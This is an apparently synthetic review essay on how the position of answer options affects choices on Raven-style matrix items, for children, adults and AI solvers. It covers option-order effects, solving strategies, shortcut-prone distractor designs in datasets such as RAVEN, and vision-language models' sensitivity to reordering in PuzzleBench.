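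There is fairly good evidence that people choose the correct answer slightly less often when it is listed last. Whether they choose it most often in the first position or in the middle probably depends on who is taking the test and how much they guess, and the difference between those two positions is likely to be a few percentage points at most.

### Options that are pictures

All of the evidence so far concerns the order of options, most of them written. Soto, Lions and colleagues (2024), in *The arrangement of response options in multiple-choice test items*, changed the layout of options that were pictures or graphs, which makes their experiment the closest of the group to a matrix item. Fifty-seven Chilean high-school students answered 24 science and mathematics questions with four options each. Every student saw six questions in each of four arrangements:

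- a vertical column on one page
- a vertical column with a page break in it
- a two-by-two square lettered across the rows, so that the letters trace a Z
- a two-by-two square lettered down the columns, so that they trace an inverted N

The arrangement made no significant difference to accuracy or to how difficult the students found the questions, but the page break slowed them down by roughly 8 per cent.

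This null result is weak evidence for two reasons. First, the students got only 35.3 per cent of the answers right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, so they probably knew too little for a helpful layout to make much difference. Second, each arrangement received only 342 answers, so the difference between any two arrangements has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. An effect four times as large as the biggest one in the Iranian exam could have gone unnoticed.

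Two older experiments with written options also found no significant effect. Follman and colleagues (1969) gave 80 college students a 53-item comprehension test with the options in either a column or a row, and scores were somewhat higher with the column. Bendulo and colleagues (2017) compared a column, a row and both kinds of square, using a 60-item test of general culture with 176 students. The three null results make a large effect of layout on total scores unlikely, but the samples were too small to rule out a difference of two or three points.

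Soto and colleagues also interviewed 55 of the students. When the options were in a column, 91 per cent said they read from A to D. When the options were in a square, 60 per cent said they read across the rows, 26 per cent said they read down the columns, and the others did something else or varied their route. The students also thought squares were better for comparing the options, by 83 per cent to 9. These are reports from memory, not measurements of where the students looked. If they are accurate, "the first option" means much the same thing for everyone in a list but not in a grid, and the printed options of a matrix item usually form a grid.

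### What carries over to a matrix item

If position affected the 36 items of the main Advanced test as much as it affected the Iranian exam questions, moving every key from the first position to the fourth would lower the score of a person of middling ability by about 0.6 of a mark. But Raven's harder items have eight options, and Hohensinn and Baghaei call for research on longer sets because the handicap might grow towards the end. If it grew at the same average rate, putting the key in eighth place would lower a 50 per cent chance of a correct answer to about 46 per cent. This extrapolates from four positions to eight, and from a list to a grid, so it is only a guide to how large a sample a Raven study would need.

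The averages may also be too low for the people whose results matter most here, the young children and people with impairments who take the Coloured test. The Iranian candidates were adults competing for university places, and in the experiment with 496 undergraduates, position swayed the weaker students more. People who can't solve an item have to choose on some other basis, and they can always use position.

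Terms like "first", "middle" and "end" don't transfer well from a single column of options to two rows. In the invented item, the key is number 5 of 8, which is in the middle of the sequence but at the left-hand edge of the lower row. People who favour the middle of the sequence should choose numbers 4 and 5 too often, while people who favour the middle of the page should choose 2, 3, 6 and 7 too often. A study of options in a column can't distinguish these preferences, because the middle of the list is also the middle of the column.

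The effect of order is also hard to separate from the effect of nearness. Exams usually print the options below the question, so the first option is also the nearest, and an advantage for the first position could be an advantage for the nearest one. Printing the options above the question would separate the two, but none of these experiments did so. Half of the 1939 result is ambiguous in the same way. When the options were in a row to the right of the matrix, children favoured the left end, which was both the nearest position and the first for anyone reading from left to right. When the options were underneath, the children tended to choose positions to the right of the middle, which reading order doesn't explain.

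Tests with spoken options are even less like Raven's tests, where people can see all the options at once and go back to any of them. In *Order Matters! Influences of Linear Order on Linguistic Category Learning*, people who heard two possible answers were more accurate when the correct one came first, perhaps because they were still processing it when the second began.

The finding about attractive distractors is the most likely to carry over to Raven-style tests, because it resembles what Miller and Raven saw when a familiar wrong figure stood in a favoured place. In the invented item, swapping the black square (number 8) with the striped star (number 4) moves the black square, a tempting copy, from after the key to just before it. The results from Chile and from Shin and colleagues suggest that this will make the item harder. If the options are below the matrix, nearness to the blank also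 predicts a harder item. If they are to the right, numbers 4 and 8 are both at the far end of their rows, so nearness predicts almost no change. If the swap still made the item harder in that layout, option order would be the better explanation.

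## Why do people's choices depend on where options stand?

An option's nearness to the blank and its place in the order can help predict how often people choose it, but they don't explain why. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, mostly after studying surveys, shopping and school examinations. Four of them could apply to matrix items, and they predict different effects when the options move.

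### Four explanations

People may stop at the first option that seems good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing. Someone who does this never compares all eight figures, so a plausible figure is more likely to be chosen if it is seen early. Eye tracking supports this explanation for surveys. Galesic (2010), in *Eye-Tracking Data*, reports that people look longer at the first few answers in a list than at the last ones, which helps explain why they tend to choose early answers whatever the content. *Investigating response order effects in web surveys using eye tracking* reports that 84 people answering agree–disagree scales did not read all the categories, although order had fairly small effects.

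Another possibility is that people choose the options they look at most, and look most at those near the blank. De Winter and colleagues cite a model of attention in which people prefer short eye movements because these take less effort than long ones. In Holzknecht's *Looking into listening*, test-takers looked longer at answers higher up the screen. Looking and choosing may well be linked, but it is uncertain which leads to the other, since people may look longer at an answer they already prefer.

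People who don't know the answer may habitually guess the same position, as some students learn to pick C when unsure. If so, position should affect only people who are guessing, and it should make no difference which figure is in the favoured position.

The fourth explanation is that people avoid or prefer the ends according to the kind of choice. Bar-Hillel (2019), in *Why Didn’t I See It Earlier?*, recalls finding that guessers in tests favoured middle answers, while restaurant customers slightly favoured dishes at the beginning or end of a menu. Menu readers take in the dishes one after another, and people remember the first and last things in a series best. A test is more like a game of hide-and-seek between the question-writer and the test-taker, in which the ends seem too conspicuous to hide the right answer. (The writer's best strategy is to place the answer at random, because then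 no pattern of guessing gains anything.)

Bar-Hillel also thinks that people choosing among identical objects, such as cans on a shelf, take the middle one because it is easiest to reach. Rodway, Schepman and Thoma (2016), in *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference*, argue instead that people believe the best things are in the middle. They reanalysed an experiment in which people chose from three faces or three paintings. When the items were attractive, people chose the left one 26 times, the middle one 44 times and the right one 27 times. When the items were unattractive, they chose the left one 23 times, the middle one 28 times and the right one 45 times. Ease of reaching can't explain why the preference for the middle disappeared. This dispute is about choices with no right answer, so it bears only indirectly on matrix items.

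The table shows which options each explanation leads one to expect people to favour in the two arrangements that Miller and Raven used.

| Explanation | Options in a line to the right | Options in rows underneath | Does it matter which figure is there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the first good-enough option, in reading order | left end | start of the top row | yes, only a plausible figure gains |
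| Looking most at what is near the blank | left end | top row, right of the middle | not necessarily |
| Guessing towards a habitual position | the usual number or place | the same number or place | no |
| Avoiding the ends, as in hide-and-seek | middle | middle | no |
| Preferring the ends, as with a menu | both ends | first and last | no |

### Two ways to solve the same item

The effect of placement probably also depends on how a person solves the item. About fifty years ago, the psychologist Richard Snow recorded people's eye movements during Raven's and other tests and asked them how they had worked. Later research has concentrated on two strategies, constructive matching and response elimination.

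In constructive matching, a person works out the answer before looking for it among the options. In the invented item, they get the shape from the rows, the shade from the columns, and the size and direction from the two triangles above the blank. They then scan the options for a full-size black triangle pointing up until they reach number 5, which matches.

In response elimination, a person turns to the options early and compares them with the matrix one at a time. The person rejects the striped star (4) immediately because the matrix has no stars or stripes. The white circle (1) looks wrong beside the black square in the bottom row. The black square (8) seems to belong there, so the person keeps it as a possible answer, along with the three black triangles (3, 5 and 7). The person then looks back at the matrix for a reason to reject one of these, returns to the options, and repeats this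 until one figure is left or the person loses patience.

Some people mix the two strategies. They find one rule, such as the shading, use it to reject options 1, 2, 4 and 6, and then look for another rule to apply to the rest. *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests* (Von Gugelberg, 2026) therefore treats the strategies as extremes, with most people somewhere in between.

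Someone who works by elimination and checks all eight options properly will choose the correct one in any arrangement. Placement can matter when a person stops early, and a simple model shows how much. Suppose a person looks at the options one at a time and takes the first that seems acceptable. They accept the correct answer, or key, with probability *a*, and the one tempting distractor with probability *b*. They are right with probability *a* if they reach the key first, but *a*(1 − *b*) if they reach the distractor first, because they must reject it before they get to the key. The order of the two figures therefore changes the chance of a correct answer by *ab*.

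In an invented example, someone who is eliminating options might have a 0.8 probability of accepting the correct triangle when they reach it (*a*) and a 0.4 probability of accepting the black square (*b*). Their chance of a correct answer is then 80 per cent if they reach the triangle first and 48 per cent if they reach the square first. For someone who has already worked out the answer, *a* might be 0.95 and *b* only 0.02, so the order changes their chance by about two percentage points. The striped star would have a similarly small effect on someone eliminating options, because almost nobody accepts it. The model reproduces Miller and Raven's observation that children moved on from an implausible figure and stayed with a familiar one.

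Constructive matching prevents position effects only if people work out every relevant feature of the answer. Someone who works out that the answer is a black triangle but overlooks its size and direction may find three options that fit, and choose option 3 over option 5 because it comes first. Elimination also often leaves several options, and people may then choose among them by position.

### Who uses which strategy?

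Researchers usually infer strategy from three measures of eye movement. The toggle rate is the average number of times per second that a person's gaze switches between the matrix and the options. The other two are the percentage of time on the item spent looking at the matrix, and the percentage that passes before the person first looks at the options. Suppose someone studies the invented matrix for 15 seconds, then finds the answer among the options in 5. They switch once in 20 seconds, so their toggle rate is 0.05 per second, and both other measures are 75 per cent. Someone who also takes 20 seconds, but turns to the options after 4 and switches nine times in all, has a toggle rate of 0.45 per second and first looks at the options 20 per cent of the way through.

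People with higher reasoning ability behave more like the first of these solvers. Von Gugelberg and Troche (2025), in *Individual Differences in Strategy and the Item-Position Effect in Reasoning Ability Measures*, tracked people's eyes during the main Advanced set and based their main analysis on the 164 who finished all 36 items. Reasoning ability correlated at −0.67 with a person's general toggle rate, at 0.59 with the share of time spent on the matrix and at 0.61 with how late they first looked at the options. Von Gugelberg's 2026 study of 300 people found the same three tendencies on a different matrix test. But the two samples probably overlap, because the 2025 study recruited 217 people and the first batch of the later sample was also 217 people, tested in the same city.

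The evidence on how difficulty affects strategy is contradictory. One view is that people build the answer until there are more rules than they can hold in mind, then fall back on elimination. An abstract from March 2026, *Problem-Solving Behaviour in Reasoning Tests*, cites work by Gonthier and Roulin in which people switched more often as items got harder. Von Gugelberg found instead that people switched less on harder items and spent a larger share of their time on the matrix, and that more able people adjusted more.

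Raven's tests get harder as they go, so a reaction to difficulty is hard to tell apart from practice or tiredness, which may explain part of the disagreement. Von Gugelberg (2026) used a test that mixes easy and hard items, and found that people differed more in how their behaviour changed during the test than in how they reacted to difficulty. If people do fall back on eliminating options, placement should matter most on hard items, and mainly for weaker solvers if only they use elimination.

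*The Development of Relational Reasoning*, an eye-tracking study of children and adults, found that constructive matching increased across childhood and response elimination decreased. This could explain why position seemed to influence younger children more in the data from Sigel and from Fajgelj's team. Older children and adults still used parts of the elimination strategy, and were more likely to do so on hard problems.

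Most of this evidence is correlational, and a person who can't find the rules can do little except study the options. An experiment by Loesche's team (2015) comes closer to showing cause and effect. According to de Winter and colleagues, participants looked at the options less often when the team gave them specific rules for solving matrices. This suggests that people glance at the options early partly because they don't know what to look for in the matrix.

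People also differ in how methodically they work when they have no options to look at, so working methodically is not just a reaction to the options. In *Log File Times as Indicators of Structured Figural Matrix Processing* (2025), Weber, Koch and colleagues analysed the clicks of 198 people who built each answer from a kit of 24 symbols. Each rule in a matrix governed its own group of symbols. Based on the timing of their clicks, people fell into two groups, one of which worked through the rules in a more orderly way instead of jumping between them. People who moved on faster from one rule to the next also tended to be more orderly and score higher. Splitting the total time into time before the first rule, between rules and within a rule explained a further 24 per cent of the variation in scores.

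None of this work measures the effect of placement. Both of von Gugelberg's studies scored answers only as right or wrong, so the link between a high toggle rate and a preference for nearby options is still an inference.

### Tests that block elimination

Test designers have reason to discourage elimination, because it lets people score without finding the rules. The invented item has this weakness. Among its eight options, the most common shape is a triangle (four options) and the most common shade is black (four). Only one figure is small, and only one is upside down. Someone who has never seen the matrix could find the correct answer, number 5, by picking the figure with the most common features. *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ* (Pallentin, Danner and Rummel, 2023) cites research showing that this strategy, called counting, identifies the correct answer on about half the items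 of the Advanced test. Similar shortcuts work on 35 to 75 per cent of items in other published matrix tests. Counting requires looking at all the options, so their position should have little effect on people who do it thoroughly.

Their own test, the HeiQ, has 48 items whose distractors each follow some of the matrix's rules and break others. The invented item could be changed in a similar way, to offer circles, squares and triangles in white, grey and black, leaving out only the white circle. Black and grey would then be equally common, as would triangles and squares, so counting the most common features would leave four candidates. HeiQ scores correlated at 0.81 with scores on Raven's test. They also predicted final school grades better than Raven's did, correlating with them at −0.49 (lower grades are better in Germany). These results are encouraging, but the distractors may not explain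 them, because the two tests differ in many other ways.

A test designer can also add a "none of these" option, so that ruling out seven figures no longer proves the eighth correct. *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning* describes a 26-item test with such an option. Among 64 gifted test-takers, scores on this test correlated at 0.53 with scores on the Advanced test. Because everyone had the extra option, we can't tell from this correlation whether the option helped.

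Becker, Schmitz and colleagues (2016) made the most direct comparison in *Preventing Response Elimination Strategies Improves the Convergent Validity of Figural Matrices*. They gave the same 38 matrices in three versions. In one, people constructed the answer without seeing any options. The other two offered options with different kinds of distractor, which they called conceptual and perceptual.

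| Version | Average solved | Solved, one-rule items | Solved, five-rule items | Correlation with intelligence test | Correlation with working memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No options | 44% | 64% | 22% | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Conceptual distractors | 54% | 62% | 37% | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Perceptual distractors | 58% | 65% | 57% | 0.53 | 0.35 |

Having options made no real difference on items with one rule, but it helped a lot on the two items with five rules, where constructing the whole answer is hardest. People evidently used the options when they needed help. The version without options also correlated most highly with both other measures, as one would expect if elimination makes scores less valid. But its advantage over the perceptual version was not statistically significant on either total, and judging from the pass rates, only about 50 people took each version. The evidence that the version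 without options is more valid is therefore reasonable when it is compared with the conceptual version, but weak when it is compared with the perceptual one.

Preventing people from eliminating options doesn't necessarily remove position effects. A test without options has no option order or placement, although its construction kit still has a layout. Better distractors could even make placement matter more, because people who would have moved on from an implausible figure might stop at a HeiQ distractor near the blank. The HeiQ gives everyone the same item with the correct answer in the same position, so its published results can't show whether this happens.

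### Which explanation fits the Raven findings?

Miller and Raven's results fit best with the idea that children start looking near the blank and stop at the first figure that seems good enough. The children preferred the left end of the line, which counts against the idea that they avoid the ends. When the options were underneath, they preferred the middle-right, which counts against both reading order and a fixed habit of choosing one position. Nearness to the blank explains both preferences, but not why it mattered which figure was in the favoured place. Stopping early would explain that, because children would settle on a nearby figure only if it seemed good enough.

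Other findings suggest that people can start searching the options from a different position. Forbes, for example, attributed the popularity of position 1 to the way people scan the page. Guessing habits probably also influence people who are stuck, especially those with long experience of exams. Six-year-olds have little such experience, and they seem unlikely to have been guessing where the question-writer had put the answer.

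There is also evidence that the Raven result is not an ordinary preference for the middle. Rodway and colleagues cite an experiment by Atalay's team in which people favoured the middle product even when the display was to their left or right, whereas the children's favourite position shifted.

The nearness explanation is incomplete because it is unclear why the blank should be the starting point. De Winter and colleagues tracked the eyes of 159 engineering students who had seven minutes for 12 items from the Advanced test. The students hardly looked at the blank cell. They looked at the centre cell about 60 per cent more often than at the edge cells, and more often at visually complex cells than at simple ones. Together, a cell's centrality and perceived complexity predicted how often students looked at it, with an average correlation within items of 0.92, or 0.82 when the blank was excluded.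 These results concern attention to the matrix, not choices among the options.

They do suggest that people may start from the middle of the matrix when they turn to the options. If so, people should favor the options directly under the middle, but the children Miller and Raven tested preferred options further right. Perhaps the children were looking at the cells next to the blank, which would also explain why they copied those cells. Results from engineering students working under time pressure may not apply to six-year-olds.

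Von Gugelberg's recordings could help to settle this for adults. In both studies the options occupied a wide strip below the matrix. If the eight options were evenly spaced in one row and centred under it, option 6 was nearest to the blank, options 4 and 5 were under the middle of the matrix, and option 1 came first in reading order. Comparing the option people looked at first on each item with their final answer would show how often they chose the option where they began their search.

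## Which AI designs are unaffected by option order?

Option order affects people who stop at the first figure that seems good enough, or who fall back on a favourite position. A computer program can avoid both effects by scoring every option before choosing one. For some designs, a short proof shows that reordering the options cannot change the answer.

### Scoring each option separately

Suppose a system gives each option *o* a score s(M, o), which depends only on the matrix M and the content of that option. It then picks the option with the highest score:

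choice = the *o* for which s(M, o) is largest

This formula does not include an option's position in the list or its label. Each figure therefore keeps its score when the options are reordered, so the same figure still scores highest and the flip rate is zero.

The table applies this to three options from the invented item, with made-up scores. The last two columns show a system that adds 0.3 to the score of whichever option comes first.

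| Order of the options | Scores | Choice | Scores with 0.3 added for first place | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black triangle, upside-down triangle, black square | 2.0, 1.8, 0.7 | black triangle | 2.3, 1.8, 0.7 | black triangle |
| upside-down triangle, black triangle, black square | 1.8, 2.0, 0.7 | black triangle | 2.1, 2.0, 0.7 | upside-down triangle |
| black square, upside-down triangle, black triangle | 0.7, 1.8, 2.0 | black triangle | 1.0, 1.8, 2.0 | black triangle |

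Three options can appear in six orders. Without the bonus, the system picks the black triangle in all six, but with it, the system picks the upside-down triangle in the two orders where that figure comes first. It never picks the black square, which trails by 1.3 points, much more than the bonus. A bonus like this changes answers only when the best options have similar scores, which probably happens most on hard items.

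The proof holds except when scores tie. If both triangles scored 2.0, the formula would not determine which to pick, and many programs keep the first maximum they find. Ties are rare when scores have many decimal places but common when scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10. Picking at random among tied options removes the advantage of coming first, but the answer may differ between runs.

The system also has to score all the options before choosing one. A program that accepted the first figure with a score above 1.5 would pick the upside-down triangle in three of the six orders, much as a hurried person might.

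A system can compare the options with one another and still be unaffected by their order, if the comparison treats them all alike. For example, it could subtract the average score, which is 1.5 here, from each score and get 0.5, 0.3 and −0.8. Each result depends on all three options, but reordering them doesn't change it because the average stays the same.

### Programs that work out the answer first

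Kunda and colleagues describe the Affine and Set Transformation Induction model (ASTI), a program that solves Raven's items by constructive matching. It works directly on the pixels of the figures. It searches the rows, columns and diagonals of the matrix for a transformation that turns one cell into the next, such as rotating a figure, reflecting it, or adding or removing a part. It applies the best-fitting transformation to the cells near the blank to produce a predicted image of the answer. It then compares this image with each option and picks the most similar one.

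ASTI predicts the missing entry from the matrix alone, then scores each answer option by its similarity to that prediction. Option order can therefore affect its choice only when options tie for the highest score. ASTI solves 50 of the 60 items on the Standard test.

Ten errors are too few to analyse, so Kunda and colleagues removed parts of the program in different combinations to create 96 versions, which solved between 15 and 50 items. Together, these versions chose repetition distractors more often than random guessing would, and difference distractors less often. ASTI mostly builds its prediction from the cells next to the blank, so a poor prediction tends to resemble one of them. In the invented item, a version that could only copy figures unchanged might predict a grey triangle or a black square. It would then choose number 2 or number 8, wherever that figure was placed.

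This result shows that a solver can make many repetition errors without preferring any position, so the children's picking copies of neighbouring cells, even frequently, isn't in itself evidence that they preferred near options. The children may have copied for a different reason than the solver, and Kunda and colleagues caution that some of the 96 versions may not be plausible models of human thinking.

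Generative solvers work the same way but use neural networks, which learn from examples how to produce the missing image. *Towards Generative Abstract Reasoning* (Shi, Li and Xue, 2024) presents one called RAISE. It represents each figure as numbers that roughly correspond to attributes such as shape and size. It then selects a learned rule for each attribute, predicts the numbers for the missing figure, and converts them into an image. RAISE needs no distractors during training. Most other generative solvers use the options in training, but like RAISE they choose by comparing a finished prediction with each option, so reordering the options at test time doesn't affect the choice.

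Programs that work by elimination can also be unaffected by option order. *RAVEN* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes a solver that counts how many of an item's rules each option satisfies and picks the option with the highest count. The researchers gave it the rules and an exact description of every figure, and it solved every item. Only one option satisfies all the rules, so options never tie for first place. The solver also checks all eight options, whereas people may stop early.

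### Neural networks with fixed slots

Many early neural networks for matrix items had no such protection. *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018) compared two ways of presenting the options. The standard networks received 16 images at once, eight from the matrix and eight options, stacked like the colour layers of a photograph. A variant called Wild-ResNet and the Wild Relation Network (WReN), which compares images in pairs, received the matrix with one option at a time.

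In a stacked design, each option occupies a fixed slot, and the network answers with a slot number. Each slot has its own weights, the numbers adjusted in training, so the network may become better at recognising a correct figure in some slots than in others. If slot 3 holds the correct figure unusually often in the training items, the network can also learn to favour slot 3 whatever figure is in it. Shuffling the options in the training items removes the advantage of favouring a slot, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will choose the same figure when an item's options are reordered.

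The RAVEN paper tested both kinds of design. RAVEN is a dataset of 70,000 computer-generated items with eight options each, in seven visual arrangements, such as one centred figure per cell or a grid of small figures. The researchers trained the networks on 60% of the items and tested them on another 20%.

| Network | How it receives the options | Does the design rule out an effect of order? | Accuracy |
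|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, which processes images in sequence | one after another | no | 13.1% |
| WReN | each one separately, with the matrix | yes, except in ties | 14.7% |
| CNN, a simple image-recognition network | all together, in slots | no | 37.0% |
| ResNet-18, a deeper image-recognition network | all together, in slots | no | 53.4% |

Chance is 12.5 per cent, and college students averaged 84.4 per cent on a sample of the items. These networks are now mainly of historical interest, but their results show that protection from order effects doesn't indicate how accurate a network is. WReN barely beat chance despite having that protection, while ResNet-18 was the most accurate network without it. The accuracies alone can't show whether the slot-based networks favoured particular answer positions.

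Later that year the same group designed a network that order cannot affect. In *Learning Perceptual Inference by Contrasting*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) argue that an ideal solver should rank figures instead of classifying an item by the slot that holds its answer. Their network, CoPINet, completes the matrix with each option in turn and extracts features from each completed matrix. It then adds up the features for all the options and subtracts a summary of that total from each option's features. This makes the differences between options stand out, and the total is the same in any order.

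They also describe WReN as sensitive to reordering because it tags each image with a position. This seems to be wrong for the answer options. According to *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks* (2020), the tag has nine possible values, one for each cell of the matrix. Every option would go in the ninth cell, so they would all get the same tag. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019) also notes that WReN puts every option through the same reasoning process.

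The tags do make WReN sensitive to swapping rows or columns of the matrix, which Zhang, Jia and colleagues count as reordering too. They found that performance fell by 28 per cent without the tags, and concluded that the network had been memorising positions. But Yang and Kunda point out that the tags also indicate which images share a row or column. A solver needs that information to find the rules.

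### Why language models have no such guarantee

A general-purpose language model usually receives the matrix and all the options in one prompt. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025) gives an example in which each figure is a list of 13 numbers. The options appear one after another, labelled "Answer #0" to "Answer #7", and the model must reply with the number of the one it chooses.

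Order can affect this process in several ways. The model's internal representation of an option depends on the text before it and on its place in the prompt, so the same 13 numbers produce different internal values as Answer #1 and as Answer #6. The model may also be more inclined to write some labels than others. (Counting from zero helps to separate these causes, because a preference for the label "1" would favour the second option, and a preference for first place would favour "Answer #0".)

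Vision-language models, which take both images and text, typically divide a picture into patches and record where each patch is. If the matrix and options are combined in a single image, moving an option therefore changes the input, even if every figure looks the same.

A model whose design allows option order to affect its answers will not necessarily show that effect. Giving each option a probability and picking the highest does not rule the effect out. The Jev-style models that Song and colleagues tested work this way, but they receive the whole list of options at once, and reordering the list changed many of their answers.

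A researcher could restore the guarantee by showing the model each option in a separate conversation, without a label, and asking it to score how well the option completes the matrix. A program would then pick the option with the highest score. This takes eight requests instead of one, and random variation in the model's replies could still change the result from run to run. The model also can't compare similar options side by side, which might have helped it notice the direction of the triangle in the invented item. Alternatively, the model could describe the missing figure before it receives any options, and a separate program could find the closest match, as ASTI does.

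### Finding the key without the matrix

A system unaffected by option order may still get the right answer without solving the problem. Suppose an item has the five options below, and the matrix is hidden. The last column shows the total number of differences in size, shade and shape between each option and the other four.

| Option | Total differences from the other four |
|---|---|
| large grey triangle | 7 |
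| large black square | 6 |
| large black triangle | 4 |
| small black triangle | 7 |
| large black circle | 6 |

The large black triangle has the lowest total and also the most common features. If the item's designer made each distractor by changing one feature of the key, the large black triangle must be the key.

The original RAVEN items have this weakness. To make each distractor, the generating program changed one attribute of the key, such as its size or colour. Zhang, Gao and colleagues chose this method because it saved computation and made the wrong options hard to tell from the right one. It also forces a solver that works from the matrix to find every rule, since missing one leaves several options that fit. But because all seven distractors are variations on the key, a solver can identify the key from the options alone. When Yang and Kunda draw the options as points and link any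 two that differ in one attribute, the links form a star with the key at its centre.

Networks can learn to find that centre. Yang and Kunda report that some reached accuracies of 70 to over 90 per cent in context-blind tests, where they received only the options. Yang, Sanyal and colleagues (2022) add in *Automatic Item Generation of Figural Analogy Problems* that these models were even more accurate with only the options than with complete items.

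This casts doubt on what the early RAVEN results measured. The CNN and ResNet-18 received all the options together and could compare them to find the one that the others were variations of, but WReN received one option at a time and could not use this shortcut. Some of the apparent difference in reasoning ability may therefore be due to which models could use the shortcut.

WReN's lowest scores fit this explanation. In three of the seven arrangements it got only 6 to 8 per cent right, well below chance. Each arrangement had about 2,000 test items, so bad luck can't explain that. A tendency to choose one slot can't explain it either, provided the keys were evenly spread. WReN must have been choosing wrong figures for their content. For example, a network that always chose the darkest figure would often pick a distractor, because a key surrounded by variations on itself is rarely the most extreme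 option.

### Why shuffling does not remove the flaw

Reordering the five options in the example does not change their totals, so the large black triangle still has the lowest. A solver that picks the option with the lowest total will choose the same figure in every order and have a flip rate of zero. CoPINet is also unaffected by option order, but it works by separating what the options have in common from what distinguishes them, which is the information used in this shortcut. Its human-level accuracy on the original RAVEN is therefore weak evidence of reasoning.

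Shuffling only ends the advantage of favouring a slot that holds the key unusually often. Removing the answer-set shortcut requires different distractors.

Two teams made new distractors for RAVEN in 2021 and kept its matrices. Hu and colleagues produced Impartial-RAVEN (I-RAVEN). Their method picks three attributes of the correct answer, chooses one alternative value for each, and offers all eight combinations. For example, if the attributes are shape (triangle or square), colour (black or grey) and size (large or small), each value appears in four options. Every option has a total of 12 differences from the others, so neither these totals nor the most common features identify the correct answer.

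Benny and colleagues generated the answer options in RAVEN-FAIR differently. Their program starts with the correct answer and changes one attribute to make a second option. It then repeatedly picks any existing option and changes one of its attributes to make another. Linking each option to the one it was made from gives an irregular tree, and the correct answer isn't necessarily at its centre.

When researchers trained the RAVEN paper's baseline network and CoPINet on the options alone, both scored below 20 per cent on both repaired datasets. Yang and Kunda consider a result slightly above chance acceptable, because good distractors must partly resemble the correct answer.

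They suspect that RAVEN-FAIR still contains a weaker clue, which a solver could exploit by always choosing the option with the most links to other options. A calculation supports this. The first distractor is always made from the key, the second is made from it half the time, the third a third of the time, and so on. If each distractor is linked to the option it was made from, the key has about 2.6 links on average and each distractor about 1.6. The clue is unreliable on any one item, but over many items a solver that sees only the options should be able to use it to score above chance.

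The repaired options also affect different kinds of solver differently. *Abstracting Concept-Changing Rules for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrix Problems* (2023) trained networks on the original RAVEN and tested them on both versions. A ResNet-50 fell from 21.2 per cent on the original to 12.9 per cent on I-RAVEN, and a CNN fell from 16.1 to 12.9, which left both close to chance. (Their scores on the original are lower than those in the RAVEN paper, perhaps because each network trained on only one visual arrangement.)

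Some generative solvers, which predict the answer first, did better on the repaired version, I-RAVEN. Shi and colleagues report that PrAE rose from 80.0 to 85.7 per cent and ALANS from 54.3 to 62.8. The repair removes a shortcut for systems that compare options, but it probably makes the items easier for generative solvers because the distractors differ from the correct answer in 1.7 attributes on average instead of one. A slightly inaccurate prediction is therefore more likely to be closer to the correct answer than to any distractor.

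PGM, a dataset of about 1.2 million items introduced with WReN, also contains clues in its answer options. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) cites a ResNet that scored 22 per cent on PGM from the options alone, while Wild-ResNet, which also received the matrix, scored 48 per cent. The 22 per cent score is therefore a more sensible baseline for Wild-ResNet than the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing.

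Psychologists had identified the problem long before anyone built these datasets. *Convergence principles* (White and Zammarelli, 1981) proposed three formal rules for deducing the correct answer from the set of options, applied them to two intelligence tests, and reported an experiment that supported the idea. According to Kunda and colleagues' summary of the finding for Raven's tests, many items can be solved from the patterns among the options. ASTI can't use such patterns, because it makes its prediction before comparing any options. A language model that receives all eight options at once might use the patterns, so it could answer correctly in every order without having found the rules of the matrix.

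## Do language and vision-language models change their answers when options are reordered?

Most of the models tested change at least some of their answers when the options are reordered. The share of answers that change ranges from under 1 per cent to more than 40 per cent, depending on the model, the questions and probably whether the model reasons before it answers. Few of the questions were matrix items, so these figures are only a rough guide to Raven's tests. Newer models may also behave differently.

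### Puzzles with the answer always in one place

The closest test to a Raven item is a jigsaw task in *PuzzleBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The model sees a picture with one tile missing and picks the tile from four options, much as a child does on the single-picture items of the Coloured test. The benchmark's five other tasks, also generated automatically, involve counting icons, counting Chinese characters, finding a word in a grid, adding up numbers and spotting differences between two pictures.

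Ten models took the test twice. In the first run, the correct answer was always option B in most tasks and always option A in the word search. In the second run, its position varied at random. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent on the jigsaw and 29 per cent overall.

| Model | All tasks, fixed place | All tasks, random place | Change (points) | Jigsaw, fixed | Jigsaw, random |
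|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.2 | 31.0 | −12.2 | about 47 | 31.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 43.2 | 33.1 | −10.1 | 37.0 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.2 | 37.7 | −5.5 | 43.3 | 23.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 46.9 | 41.5 | −5.4 | 25.6 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.9 | 48.3 | −3.6 | 48.1 | 25.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.9 | 40.4 | −2.5 | 48.6 | 32.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 33.2 | 31.9 | −1.3 | 23.7 | 24.8 |
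| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20.7 | 22.1 | +1.4 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.6 | 25.0 | +2.4 | 28.8 | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-small | 21.8 | 24.4 | +2.6 | 23.0 | 21.7 |

Zhang and colleagues highlight the drops in score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and InternVL2.5-78B, the best models of their kind, but GPT-4o and Qwen-VL-Max dropped much further. On the jigsaw, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 48 per cent to the level of guessing. Each jigsaw score is based on 1,920 puzzles, so chance can't explain a drop that large. Its original score apparently came mostly from a preference for the position that always held the correct tile.

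The adding task supports this reading. GPT-4o got 66.8 per cent of the sums right when the correct total was always in the same position, 25.8 per cent when its position varied, and 7.3 per cent when it had to write the total without options. In the fixed-position version, the four totals also rose from A to D, so the model may have favoured the second number in an ascending list rather than the letter B.

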